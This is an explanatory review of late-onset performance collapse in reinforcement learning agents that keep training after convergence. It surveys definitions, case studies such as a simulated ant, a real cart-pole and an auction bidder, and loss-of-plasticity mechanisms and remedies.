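# Late-onset collapse in reinforcement learning agents that keep training after convergence

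## What late-onset collapse is

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of them. Performance usually climbs steeply and then levels off, which practitioners tend to take as a sign that training has converged. In late-onset collapse, an agent performs near its best for a long time, and then its performance drops by a large amount and stays low, even though training continues exactly as before.

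*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes a run in which a language model with 7 billion parameters learned to write short lists of hints for a larger model, whose weights stayed fixed. The smaller model earned reward when the larger one solved hard mathematics problems with the hints. The score was the share of unseen problems that the larger model solved at least once in 128 attempts. It rose for about 200 training steps, then fluctuated around 0.38 to 0.40 for about 500 more. Around step 750 it dropped sharply to about 0.28, and it had only partly recovered when the run ended at step 900. Just before the drop, the smaller model began writing lists so long that they hit the length limit, and near step 720 about 60% of them did. A second run, which differed only in how it converted the larger model's successes into reward, kept scoring around 0.38 to 0.40 until it ended at step 750.

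Around the time of the fall, the entropy of the model's policy rose, as did the KL divergence between that policy and the one it started from.

### The vocabulary of a training run

A policy is the rule, here always a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action in a given situation and highest if all actions are equally likely. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, such as the current policy from an earlier version, and is zero when the two are identical.

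The return is the total reward that follows from a given moment. Algorithms often discount it, so later rewards count for less. Single returns are noisy, so many algorithms also train a value function, or critic, which estimates the expected return from a situation or from taking an action in it. An action's advantage is the difference between how well it turned out and the critic's estimate.

A critic that learns from complete returns has to wait for them. Bootstrapping avoids the wait by training the critic towards the next reward plus its own discounted estimate of the next state's value, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. Because the target includes one of the critic's own estimates, an error in one estimate can spread to others.

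Algorithms also differ in the data they learn from. Some collect fresh data with the current policy, use it for a few updates and then discard it. Others draw training examples from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, so many of the examples come from older versions of the policy.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, uses fresh data. It runs the current policy for a while, makes several passes of updates over what it gathered, and starts again. During those passes the policy drifts away from the one that produced the data, and PPO tries to keep the drift small. It computes a probability ratio for each action taken,

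$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

which is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. It then maximizes the clipped objective

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right],$$

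where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\epsilon$ is a small number, say 0.2. Suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.10 and the action turned out well. The objective rises as the new policy lifts that probability to 0.12 and is flat beyond it, so a further increase gains nothing. If the action turned out badly, the objective stops rewarding reductions below 0.08. Taking the minimum matters when a probability has moved the wrong way: the objective then counts the damage in full, and the gradient still pulls back. The limit makes a large difference in practice. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues obtained an average of 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no limit at all.

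However, clipping only limits the incentive to change an action's probability. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that it doesn't bound the probability ratio or the KL divergence. Once an action reaches the limit, its own gradient vanishes, but updates meant for other situations change the same weights and can move its probability further. Training can also still collapse with clipping. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) found that PPO with its standard settings collapses on the Atari game Phoenix when training runs to 200 million steps.

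### Putting numbers on the definition

"Large" and "lasting" leave a lot of room. A late-onset collapse has four parts, and a usable criterion needs numbers for the last three:

1. a peak, the best score the agent has reached;
2. a plateau, during which the score stays within a stated distance of the peak for a stated number of steps;
3. a drop below the peak of a stated size, larger than the ordinary wobble of the plateau;
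4. persistence, meaning that the score stays down for a stated number of steps while training continues with unchanged settings.

The size of the drop can be measured as a drawdown, the gap between the current score and the highest score so far. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) borrowed this measure from economics in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. In the hint-writing run, the score held a plateau for about 500 steps, and then the drawdown reached at least 0.10, about a quarter of the plateau score. The run is a weaker example of persistence, because only about 150 steps remained after the fall and the score had partly recovered.

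Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a precise criterion for collapse in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. They trained a small reasoning model on mathematics while rewarding it for brevity, and tested it on 500 problems. They count a run as collapsed if accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for at least 200 consecutive steps and the average length of the model's reasoning falls below a threshold, which is 500 tokens (word fragments) for that test. One run, with a moderate penalty on the length of wrong answers, scored 88.2%, 86.8% and 87.6% at steps 200, 400 and 600, then fell to 82.8%, 67.8% and 66.2% at steps 800, 1,000 and 1,200.

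Few would dispute the label for that run, but the criterion has limitations. Lee and colleagues scored the model only every 200 steps, so "200 consecutive steps" can mean as little as two low scores in a row. The length condition restricts the definition to failures in which the model writes too little to reason properly. A model that lost twenty points while still writing at length would not qualify. The criterion also doesn't require the score to hold steady before it falls. Another of their runs, with a weaker penalty, was down to 76.0% by step 600, after only two high scores, and gets the same label.

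Four other criteria from 2026 also do not require a plateau. *SUN* (2026), which concerns robot learning, defines collapse as a success rate at least 50% below the earlier peak. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) dates collapse to the first evaluation with accuracy below 0.01 and treats persistence and recovery as separate observations. *RHyVE* (2026) requires a high best score and a low score at the end of training. *Zero Collapse* (2026) requires reward to reach 5 at some point and average less than 1 over the final 100 epochs. It classes the collapse as "delayed" if the last epoch with a reward of 5 or more comes at least a fifth of the way through the run. Published collapse rates therefore mix agents that had apparently converged with agents that had scored well only briefly, and rates from different papers are hard to compare.

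How often a method appears to collapse depends as much on the length of the run as on the threshold. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) trained the same search agent ten times and counted the runs whose score dropped to near zero without recovering. Only one had collapsed by step 200, so the method would have looked fairly stable if training had stopped there, but seven had collapsed by step 500 and nine by step 1,000.

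A drop in performance counts as a collapse only if it persists, however deep it is. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) compared ways of adding self-distillation, in which a model learns partly from its own outputs, to the training of agents for simulated household tasks. One run had a deep but temporary dip. It reached 60.0% success at step 35, scored at most 4.3% in six successive evaluations from step 45 to step 70, and then recovered to 79.3% by step 100. Another run collapsed, though it never came near zero. It peaked at 85.0% at step 60 and ended at 51.4%, with its last three scores averaging 50.5%.

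### Why a flat curve does not mean that learning has stopped

A network changes a great deal during a plateau, which makes a later fall easier to explain. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) resumed training five image classifiers whose performance had already converged and followed their weights for ten more passes through the data. The weights kept moving by a nearly constant amount at each step and got steadily further from where they had started. Reinforcement learning agents lack the fixed images and labels that these classifiers trained on, so there is little reason to expect an agent's weights to move any less.

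Behaviour also changes. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, studied agents that play Atari games by estimating the value of each action and preferring the highest. Late in training, when performance was flat, a single update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of situations. This held even for Pong, where play was arguably optimal. More than 50 practitioners estimated how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of situations. Their median estimate was 1,000, but in a typical run it takes one.

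An agent's policy also determines its data, so a small change in behaviour can alter what the agent learns from next. When the policy changes, the agent visits different situations, which changes both the inputs to its networks and the returns that the critic has to fit. This feedback loop does not seem to be the main source of the churn, since Schaul and colleagues found a similar amount when they held the data fixed.

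The score may show none of this. In many situations, several actions have nearly the same value, so switching between them doesn't immediately lower the score. A test of final answers also doesn't measure how the agent reaches them. In the run by Lee and colleagues that held its accuracy until step 600, the average output shrank from 5,111 tokens at step 200 to 2,912 at step 600, while accuracy moved by less than 1.5 points. By then, the agent's behaviour had already shifted well toward the failure that followed.

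### What only looks like collapse

Stagnation is the easiest case to distinguish from late-onset collapse. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) describes agents that stop improving, often well below the best achievable return. A stagnating agent does not lose the performance it has already reached.

Noise is harder to rule out. In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026) tested one unchanged robot policy four times, with 210 attempts per test, and got success rates between 0.548 and 0.629. With that much spread (a standard deviation of 0.0375), the highest of ten test scores would be about 0.06 above the policy's true success rate on average, so a policy that never changed would appear to have fallen from a peak. More frequent testing raises the apparent peak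 further, which fits Chan and colleagues' advice to compare drawdowns only between experiments that evaluate equally often.

Pooling several evaluations helps avoid overcounting collapses. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu counted a task as collapsed when its success rate fell below half its starting value, and they fixed four versions of the rule in advance. In one run, all seven tasks were below the threshold at the last evaluation, but only four were when they pooled the last five evaluations. In another, two tasks fell below the threshold at some point, but none counted as collapsed in the pooled data. Their training never raised performance above its starting point, so these are not late-onset collapses in the full sense, but pooling helps measure those too. Their warning that an average over tasks can look good while the agent loses one of them completely also applies to late-onset collapse.

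Sometimes an agent's score falls because its environment has changed while its policy has stayed the same. In *SoK*, a review of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) point to attackers who adapt and computer systems that evolve, either of which can have this effect. Testing a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during the plateau, under current conditions usually shows whether this happened. If the checkpoint also does badly, continued training did not cause the loss.

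In the remaining case, the policy was never good outside the situations it was tested in. McFadden and colleagues describe agents that are optimal in simulation but have blind spots, because the simulation hid part of what matters in a real network. When such an agent encounters a blind spot, its operators see a failure after a long record of success. But the agent has lost no ability, since it would still pass the original test, and the checkpoint from the plateau would have failed in the same situation.

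### A fall, or only an end to improvement

A mechanism can be present in a run that collapsed without explaining the collapse. For example, if a network loses all ability to learn, that on its own should make performance level off, since an agent that cannot learn anything new has no obvious reason to get worse at what it already does well. An explanation of late-onset collapse therefore has to account for a fall from a high level of performance, not only an end to improvement.

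To predict a collapse, an explanation must identify what pushes the policy away from good behaviour and why the usual correction fails. In a healthy run, worse actions bring lower returns, their advantages turn negative, and the next updates make them less likely. This correction can reverse a large drop, as when the household agent recovered from under 5% success to 79.3%, though a distillation signal helped it. But Yardımcı and Çoğurcu observe that a policy that still succeeds occasionally receives reward to learn from, while one whose success rate has fallen to zero may never receive that reward again. A mechanism that only disables the correction can explain why a collapse lasts, but not what started it.

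## Agents that learned a task and then lost it

In three experiments, agents got worse although their task stayed the same. One agent controlled a simulated robot on a floor with constant friction, another balanced a real pole, and the third bid in auctions against an opponent whose bid never varied.

### A simulated ant on an unchanging floor

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train an ant-like robot with eight joints to move forward. The ant earned reward for distance and for each time step it kept going, and lost reward for large actions and hard contact with the ground. An episode lasted up to 1,000 steps and ended early if the ant jumped too high. The policy and critic were separate networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 units.

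Dohare and colleagues held the friction constant for 50 million steps and repeated the run 30 times. The simulated ant's average reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode, and it never relearned to walk efficiently. Researchers usually stop such experiments at 3 million steps, about where the average peaked. Dohare and colleagues say the longer run is their only departure from common practice. They got similar declines with two other simulated robots, Hopper and Walker, in runs of up to 100 million steps.

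The ant failed even though its environment never changed and it still had room to improve. When PPO was combined with a mild penalty on large weights and continual backpropagation, which keeps reinitializing a few little-used units, the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps. Used alone, the weight penalty had to be strong to prevent the decline, and the ant then got stuck with a mediocre policy.

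The experiment clearly shows a large and lasting fall in performance, but the published curve doesn't show whether the ant held its best performance for long beforehand. The curve is an average over 30 runs, so it would slope down gradually even if every ant had walked well for a while and then failed suddenly, each at a different time.

Dohare and colleagues attribute the result to two separate problems. The agent forgot a good policy, which is why its performance dropped, and it could not learn a good policy again, which is called loss of plasticity. By the end, most of the network's units were dormant, which better explains the failure to relearn than the drop in performance.

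In a second version of the experiment, the friction changed every 2 million steps to a random value between 0.02 and 2.00, so the ant had to keep adjusting how it walked. Over 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. With methods that coped better, performance dipped at each change and then recovered.

Part of the trouble came from Adam, the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, and by default the second reaches much further back in training. Making both reach equally far back made the largest weight changes much smaller and the failure less severe. But the ant still did much worse after the first two changes of friction, so oversized weight changes were probably only part of the problem.

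### A physical cart-pole

In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) used a real motor-driven cart on a rail, with a freely swinging pole attached. The agent had to swing the pole upright and keep it there. Twenty times a second, it chose to drive the cart left or right or to stop it.

The method uses a single network, with no separate policy network, to estimate the future cost of each action (a cost is a negative reward). The agent takes the action with the lowest estimate, apart from occasional random actions during training. After each episode of up to 400 steps, the method adds the new data to a replay buffer that never discards anything. It then computes a bootstrapped target for every stored step and trains the network towards those targets, doing both four times. It trains the same network from the first episode to the last.

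Lange and colleagues did five training runs of 500 episodes each and tested the agent after every episode with random actions switched off. All five runs found a good policy within 120 episodes, and their learning curves were very similar. Between about episodes 100 and 200, the vast majority of policies got the pole upright and kept it there for the rest of the test. After about episode 200, in all five runs, most policies let the pole lean too far, dropped it, or strayed from the middle of the track. Another 300 episodes of training didn't fix this. The cart-pole is the clearest late-onset collapse of the three cases because performance plateaued before a lasting fall, though the agents became unreliable rather than losing the skill entirely.

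Some of the apparent decline came from how Lange and colleagues measured it. Each test began wherever the previous training episode had left the cart and pole, but only after the network had finished its updates. These updates took longer as the replay buffer grew, so a swinging pole had more time to come to rest. A pole at rest is harder to swing up, so later policies faced harder tests. They use this to explain a slight worsening between episodes 120 and 200, which also appeared in all five runs.

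The same effect can't easily explain the larger decline that followed. By about episode 200, when that decline began, the pole had practically no energy left at the start of a test, so the starting conditions had stopped getting harder in this respect. A few isolated spikes of very high cost after episode 200 seem to have been bad luck. Most of those tests began with the cart close to the end of the rail, and the policies performed about as well as neighbouring ones when the team retested them from random positions.

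A single short test can also make a policy look better than it is. The policy saved after episode 105 of one run, during the plateau, looked fine in its 20-second test. In several of five longer tests, which lasted up to four minutes, it balanced the pole for a while and then dropped it. On average it needed 845 steps to get the pole up for good, compared with 71 for the policy saved after episode 134. The published long tests from that run stop at episode 206, when the policy still did well. Estimates of the later decline therefore rely mainly on short tests, though there are about 1,500 of them across the five runs.

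The team also checked whether the later data prevented a network from learning good control. They trained a fresh network on all 500 episodes of a run, without collecting new data. While the resulting policy was balancing the pole, the pole leaned 1.19 degrees on average, the smallest average in the comparison. Policy 134 averaged 1.24 degrees, a difference within the noise, but the result still shows that a network could learn good control from a dataset that included the decline. The new policy ran on the same machine, so hardware wear is an unlikely explanation for the decline.

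However, this does not show that a fresh network would have avoided the decline. The fresh network was trained with a learning rate (the setting that scales each weight change) ten times smaller than in the original runs. At the original rate, training on the large dataset was less stable and gave worse policies. The team also picked the policy from partway through training, so any later decline would not have affected it.

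This limitation matters because of another offline experiment, in which Lange and colleagues trained three fresh networks on only the first 134 episodes, again with the smaller learning rate and no new data. All three learned to control the pole well, but two had clearly deteriorated within 400 rounds of updates. The agent's behaviour had no influence on its training data, so these two networks got worse without the feedback loop in which a worse policy collects worse data. That loop may still speed up a collapse. The team compares the effect to overfitting and leaves its cause open.

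### A bidder that stopped winning

The agent in *Zero Collapse* bids for advertising space in five auctions per episode, against an opponent that always bids 5. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid immediately, but the benefit of winning arrives only at the end of the episode. The best bid is therefore just above 5, so if an agent that has learned to bid well lowers its bids even slightly, it can lose every auction and earn nothing.

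The agents began with bids of around 10, so they were winning auctions from the start. They used an actor-critic method, which trains a policy (the actor) on advantages that a bootstrapped critic supplies. Each configuration had three runs of 500 epochs, with one update per epoch on 50 fresh episodes. The results depended heavily on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Outcome in all three runs |
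|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | early collapse |
| $10^{-8}$ | substantial improvement, then a lasting fall to near-zero reward |
| $10^{-9}$ | slow improvement, no collapse within 500 epochs |

The slowest runs may have been too short to show whether a small enough learning rate prevents the collapse. One of the runs at $10^{-8}$ earned its last nonzero reward at epoch 247. If progress is roughly proportional to the learning rate, a run at $10^{-9}$ would need nearly 2,500 epochs to reach the same point. *Zero Collapse* draws no conclusion about whether these agents would have stayed stable at higher reward.

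The study also examined what the critic had learned shortly before a collapse, by repeating one of the $10^{-8}$ runs and stopping it at epoch 224. In a situation with two auctions left, winning the next one with a bid just above 5 would cost about 5 and bring in 10 at the end, so it was worth about 5 more than losing. But the critic rated losing about 5 higher than winning, because it estimated future rewards at almost nothing and so counted little besides the cost of the bid. Training on those estimates pushes the policy towards losing bids.

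The critic's error could have started the fall, but the checkpoint may be too late to show which came first. By then, the policy had almost stopped winning the final auction in this situation. The study's figures imply that it was gaining only about 0.01 on average there, when a bid just above 5 would have gained nearly 5. A critic that learns from episodes full of losing bids will learn to expect very little, so its error could be partly a result of the fall.

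The agents' failure to recover is easier to explain. Once nearly all bids are below 5, the agent almost never earns a reward to learn from. The critic can still cause updates, but they don't consistently push the agent back towards winning.

Smaller updates did not reliably prevent the collapse. Under a treatment that capped the size of each weight change and used a smoother function for the policy's outputs, five of nine actor-critic runs still improved and then collapsed within 1,000 epochs. With the same treatment, none of 18 runs collapsed using REINFORCE, an older method that learns from complete returns instead of bootstrapped estimates. The comparison suggests that the bootstrapped critic was responsible, but the cap covered the actor and critic together, so the two methods didn't have exactly the same limit on policy changes. Collapse can also happen without a bad critic. Without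 the treatment, at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, all six REINFORCE runs improved briefly and then fell to near zero.

The auction runs fit late-onset collapse less well than the cart-pole runs do. The auction agents lost much of what they had learned, but the study doesn't establish that their performance had levelled off first.

### How common is it, and under what conditions?

Published counts suggest that long runs collapse fairly often, at least with some methods and tasks. Moalla and colleagues saw PPO's performance collapse in three of six Atari games and in three of four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports collapses in several MuJoCo tasks, but it leaves out the tasks where PPO stayed stable, so it is weak evidence of how often collapse happens. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint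 Selection* (2026), five of eight runs of an agent with a learned world model collapsed, although all eight used the same code.

The timing of collapse varies widely, even on similar tasks. In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) rebuilt the changing-friction ant in another simulator and trained it in 15 runs of 400 million steps each, changing the friction every 20 million. With ordinary PPO and Adam, performance reached a high peak and deteriorated only after roughly 200 to 300 million steps, whereas the original ant got worse from the first friction change, at 2 million. The two versions have different rewards and dynamics, and the new one collects data from 2,048 simulated ants at once, so step counts don't measure the same amount of training in both. Still, a run that would be very long in one setup might end well before the collapse in another.

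McCutcheon and colleagues count a collapse when return drops by at least 8,000 from an earlier peak and stays down for at least 4 million steps. With a required drop of 4,000 instead, more than 40% of the ordinary PPO runs collapsed. The friction in this task changed during training, so the rate may not carry over to a fixed task.

None of the three main experiments settles whether large networks are less prone to late collapse. The ant's networks had 256 units per layer, the cart-pole's largest layers were the same size, and the bidder's layers had only four. Lange and colleagues tried a smaller network, with two layers of 20 units, but it learned so slowly that its two runs reached their best policies at episodes 472 and 424 out of 500, leaving little time for a decline. The 7-billion-parameter model that wrote hints for a larger one shows that size alone doesn't rule out a late fall, though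 the cause may have been different.

In one cart-pole run at a tenth of the usual learning rate, the late decline was weaker or came later, and some of the steadiest policies appeared after episodes 390, 426 and 498. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, describes a "late collapse" in which training is stable for about 80 steps and then suddenly breaks down. It attributes this failure to a constant learning rate combined with falling entropy, and recommends lowering the rate gradually during the run. Moalla and colleagues observed their collapses without lowering the rate. Researchers who routinely lower it and stop after a few million steps may therefore seldom see a collapse.

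Some of this protection may only be delay, because a network with a smaller learning rate changes less in the same number of steps. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) analyse PPO mathematically in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that smaller steps should mitigate the collapse but not eliminate it. Lowering the rate towards zero would eventually stop any policy from changing, but McCutcheon and colleagues point out that this suits a single fixed task, not an agent that has to keep learning.

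## Loss of plasticity

*AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves its performance less effectively than it would improve that of a freshly initialized network. Loss of plasticity is different from forgetting, because a network can forget a skill and quickly relearn it, or keep a skill while being unable to learn another.

Psychologists reported loss of plasticity in neural networks around 2000. By 2024, researchers had found it in image classifiers and reinforcement learning agents, but they still don't agree on its cause.

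### Measuring the ability to learn

The most direct test gives a saved checkpoint something new to learn. Moalla and colleagues record the outputs of a randomly initialized network on a fixed set of inputs and train a copy of the checkpoint to reproduce them. The error that remains after a fixed amount of training is the checkpoint's capacity loss. However, a checkpoint whose outputs begin far from the targets starts at a disadvantage. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by adding random offsets between −1 and 1 to the checkpoint's own outputs and using the results as targets. They then compute the fraction of the initial error that training removes,

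$$P = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}.$$

The initial error is about the same for every checkpoint, so checkpoints can be compared. Both tests show whether a network can still fit arbitrary targets, but not whether the current policy is good or about to fail. A network that fits random targets poorly might still be able to make the small adjustments its task requires.

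Other measures need no extra training. One is the share of dormant units. If $\bar h_i$ is the average absolute output of unit $i$ over a sample of inputs, and its layer has $n$ units, the unit's relative activity is

$$s_i = \frac{\bar h_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \bar h_k}.$$

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) count a unit as dormant if $s_i$ is at most 0.01, meaning it is no more than 1% as active as the average unit in its layer. How much this matters depends on the type of unit. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If it does so for every example, it is dead. No gradient reaches its incoming weights, so training on those examples can't revive it directly. In networks with smoother units, low activity only means a unit contributes little.

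Feature rank counts the independent directions that a layer uses to represent its inputs. To compute it, Moalla and colleagues run $N$ situations through a network and collect the outputs of its last hidden layer, which has $D$ units, in an $N \times D$ matrix $\Phi$. The singular values of this matrix, $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, measure how strongly the outputs vary along each direction. The feature rank is the smallest number of directions that captures more than 99% of the total:

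$$\min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sigma_j^2} > 0.99\right\}.$$

At rank 1, the features of all situations lie almost on a single line. A low rank is not always harmful, because some tasks need few distinctions, and it is hard to say at what point simplification becomes harmful.

Researchers also track the average size of the weights, because large weights often accompany slower learning. Moalla and colleagues track the size of the pre-activations as well, which are the weighted sums to which units apply their activation function. As units die, the total output of a layer can look stable while its pre-activations grow rapidly.

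In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) tested how well such measures predict learning. They trained small networks on long sequences of changing tasks, saved checkpoints, and measured how much each checkpoint's error fell over 100 further training steps on a held-out task. For every pair of checkpoints, they checked whether each measure correctly identified the better learner, which guessing would do half the time.

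| Measure | Correct on slowly changing regression | Correct on digits with shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Feature rank (99%) | 69% | 84% |
| Share of active units | 68% | 39% |
| Optimization readiness | 98% | 90% |

Wang and colleagues' own measure, optimization readiness, is the gradient's strength relative to the remaining error, multiplied by the gradient's consistency across batches. It did best, but unlike the other two measures, it needs the targets of the task the network will learn. On the shuffled digits, the share of active units did worse than guessing.

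Wang and colleagues also prove that a network with a high feature rank can be unable to learn a task. In their construction, the network separates most inputs well but gives identical features to the two inputs it must tell apart for the task. Gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged at any learning rate. With high probability, a sufficiently wide random network would nearly solve the same task in one step.

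These measures can also miss a loss of plasticity in practice. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on shuffled digits with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Dropout made the loss of plasticity worse, although the number of dead units, the size of the weights and a related measure of rank looked much the same as without it.

### Why a learned skill would disappear

Loss of plasticity alone would stop an agent from improving but would not make it lose skills it already has, so Dohare and colleagues attributed the simulated ant's drop in performance to forgetting.

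Moalla and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation that links forgetting to lost plasticity. A policy network uses the same features to act and to learn, so enough damage to those features can destroy both abilities. The researchers trained PPO agents with separate policy and critic networks on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. They ran each robot task with two types of unit, making eight robot cases, and used five random seeds for every setting.

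The damage began with growing pre-activations, which occurred in the policy networks in every game and task. The policy's feature rank eventually declined in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot cases. Performance collapsed less often, in three games and three robot tasks.

In the Atari collapses, nearly all of the 512 units in the last hidden layer died. With almost no features left to distinguish one situation from another, the policy's output depended only on a constant term, so it chose actions with the same, nearly uniform probabilities in every situation. This is why the policy's entropy was high after the collapse, whereas an overly deterministic policy would have had low entropy.

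This account can explain why collapse comes late. The features deteriorate throughout training, but a network with hundreds of units can lose many of them and still distinguish the situations that matter. In the Atari games, severe problems appeared only when the feature rank had dropped to single digits. Until then, the score can show little of the damage.

In Phoenix, the critic's feature rank was still high when the policy failed, so the critic does not seem to have caused the collapse. In most of the games and tasks, the critic's rank fell significantly only after the policy's performance had declined and rewards had become rarer. In Gravitar, a game with few rewards, the critic's rank collapsed first.

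Moalla and colleagues made the collapse happen sooner by increasing the number of passes that PPO makes over each batch of data. They used four, six or eight passes in the Atari games and 10, 15 or 20 in the robot tasks. With more passes, pre-activations grew faster and rank fell sooner. With longer training, agents using the standard four passes also collapsed, both on Phoenix and in three runs of another game, NameThisGame. In these two games, every pass setting therefore led to collapse when training lasted long enough, but this doesn't mean that every task ends in collapse. On Q*bert, feature rank did not decline, except in one run that failed at the very start.

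The study doesn't explain why the features deteriorate. The effect of extra passes suggests that repeatedly fitting data from a changing policy contributes, but it doesn't show why pre-activations keep growing.

### How clipping stops limiting change

PPO's clipping cannot stop an update for one state from changing the policy in another. This does little harm while states have distinct features, but when their features point in the same direction, clipping can fail to limit how much the policy changes.

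Moalla and colleagues analyse a simple case with two states, two actions and one surviving feature. The probability of the first action in state $s$ is

$$\pi(a_1 \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d\,\phi(s)}},$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the feature's value in that state and $d$ is the difference between the two actions' output weights. Both states share $d$, so no update can change the policy in one state alone.

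Suppose the feature is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, and $d$ starts at zero, which gives the first action a probability of 0.5 in both. The action turned out well in both states, so training raises $d$ in small steps. With a clip limit of 1.2, the objective should stop rewarding increases in either probability once that probability reaches 0.6.

| $d$ | Probability in first state | Probability in second state |
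|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The second state reaches the limit first, and its gradient vanishes. The first state's probability is still 0.55, so its updates keep raising $d$. By the time the first state reaches 0.6, the second state's probability is about 0.69, or 1.38 times its starting value. Clipping works as designed on each sample but fails to keep the policy within the limit. If the two states had separate features, updates on the first would have left the second at 0.6.

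The overshoot grows with the difference between the features. If the second state's feature were 10, the action's probability in that state would reach 0.98. If the feature were negative, each update that made the action more likely in the first state would make it less likely in the second, even though the action was good in both.

Real networks have many changing features, unlike the example, so Moalla and colleagues examined probability ratios that had fallen below the lower clip limit in the Atari runs. On Phoenix, these ratios were unrelated to the state of the features while the features were rich, but fell much further below the limit as rank approached collapse. In the robot tasks, some ratios approached zero or infinity.

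These measurements support the proposed mechanism but do not establish the order of events, because a policy collapsing for another reason would also change a lot. Moalla and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which poor features make the clip limit less effective, and large policy changes then damage the features further. Changing the limit did not consistently hasten or delay the collapse, which suggests that adjusting the limit is not a reliable way to prevent the damage.

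Finally, the policy failed to recover. Around the time of the collapse, its capacity loss rose sharply, and successive rounds of training improved PPO's objective less and less. The network could no longer fit new targets well, so fresh data did not restore the old policy. In this case, the loss of distinct features explains the collapse, and the measured loss of plasticity explains why it lasted.

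### Evidence from repairing the network

If damaged features cause the collapse, protecting them should prevent it. Moalla and colleagues tested this with Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO), which adds a penalty for changing the policy network's pre-activations too much in one round of training:

$$L^{\text{PFO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left\lVert \phi_\theta(S_t) - \phi_{\text{old}}(S_t)\right\rVert_2^2\right].$$

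Here $\phi_\theta(S_t)$ stands for the pre-activations of the last hidden layer in state $S_t$, and $\phi_{\text{old}}(S_t)$ for their values when the agent collected the data. PFO acts on pre-activations because a dead unit's output passes no gradient back.

With PFO, none of the 15 runs on Phoenix or the 15 on NameThisGame collapsed, and these runs covered all three pass settings. Pre-activations were smaller, fewer units died, feature rank was higher and capacity loss was lower. The policy exceeded the clip limits by less. PFO also mitigated the collapse in longer Phoenix runs of 200 million steps.

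The result from Moalla and colleagues is stronger evidence than the correlations, because they changed how the features developed and the collapses disappeared. But PFO also slows changes to the policy, since the policy depends on those features, and this could account for part of the benefit. A comparison with a method that slowed the policy equally by other means would help separate the two effects.

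They also tried having the policy and critic share all layers except the last, with mixed results. Sharing made the features more stable on Phoenix and NameThisGame, where rewards are frequent. On Gravitar, the critic's poor features spread to the policy and performance collapsed. When they hid 90% of the rewards on Phoenix, sharing became harmful there too. Changes to the optimizer also improved the features in the Atari games but did not reliably prevent collapse.

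L2 regularization keeps weights small by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares. Dohare and colleagues' ant needed a strong penalty of $10^{-3}$. Even at its best setting, the penalty did not fully prevent a decline in the simulated Walker robot. On the shuffled digits, L2 regularization reduced the loss of plasticity even though units continued to die and feature rank kept falling, so small weights seem to help even when other measures get worse.

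Continual backpropagation replaces units that contribute little. For each hidden unit, it keeps a running estimate of usefulness,

$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\, u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|,$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output, $w_{ik}$ is its weight to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $\eta$ is 0.99. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if the next layer gives its output little weight.

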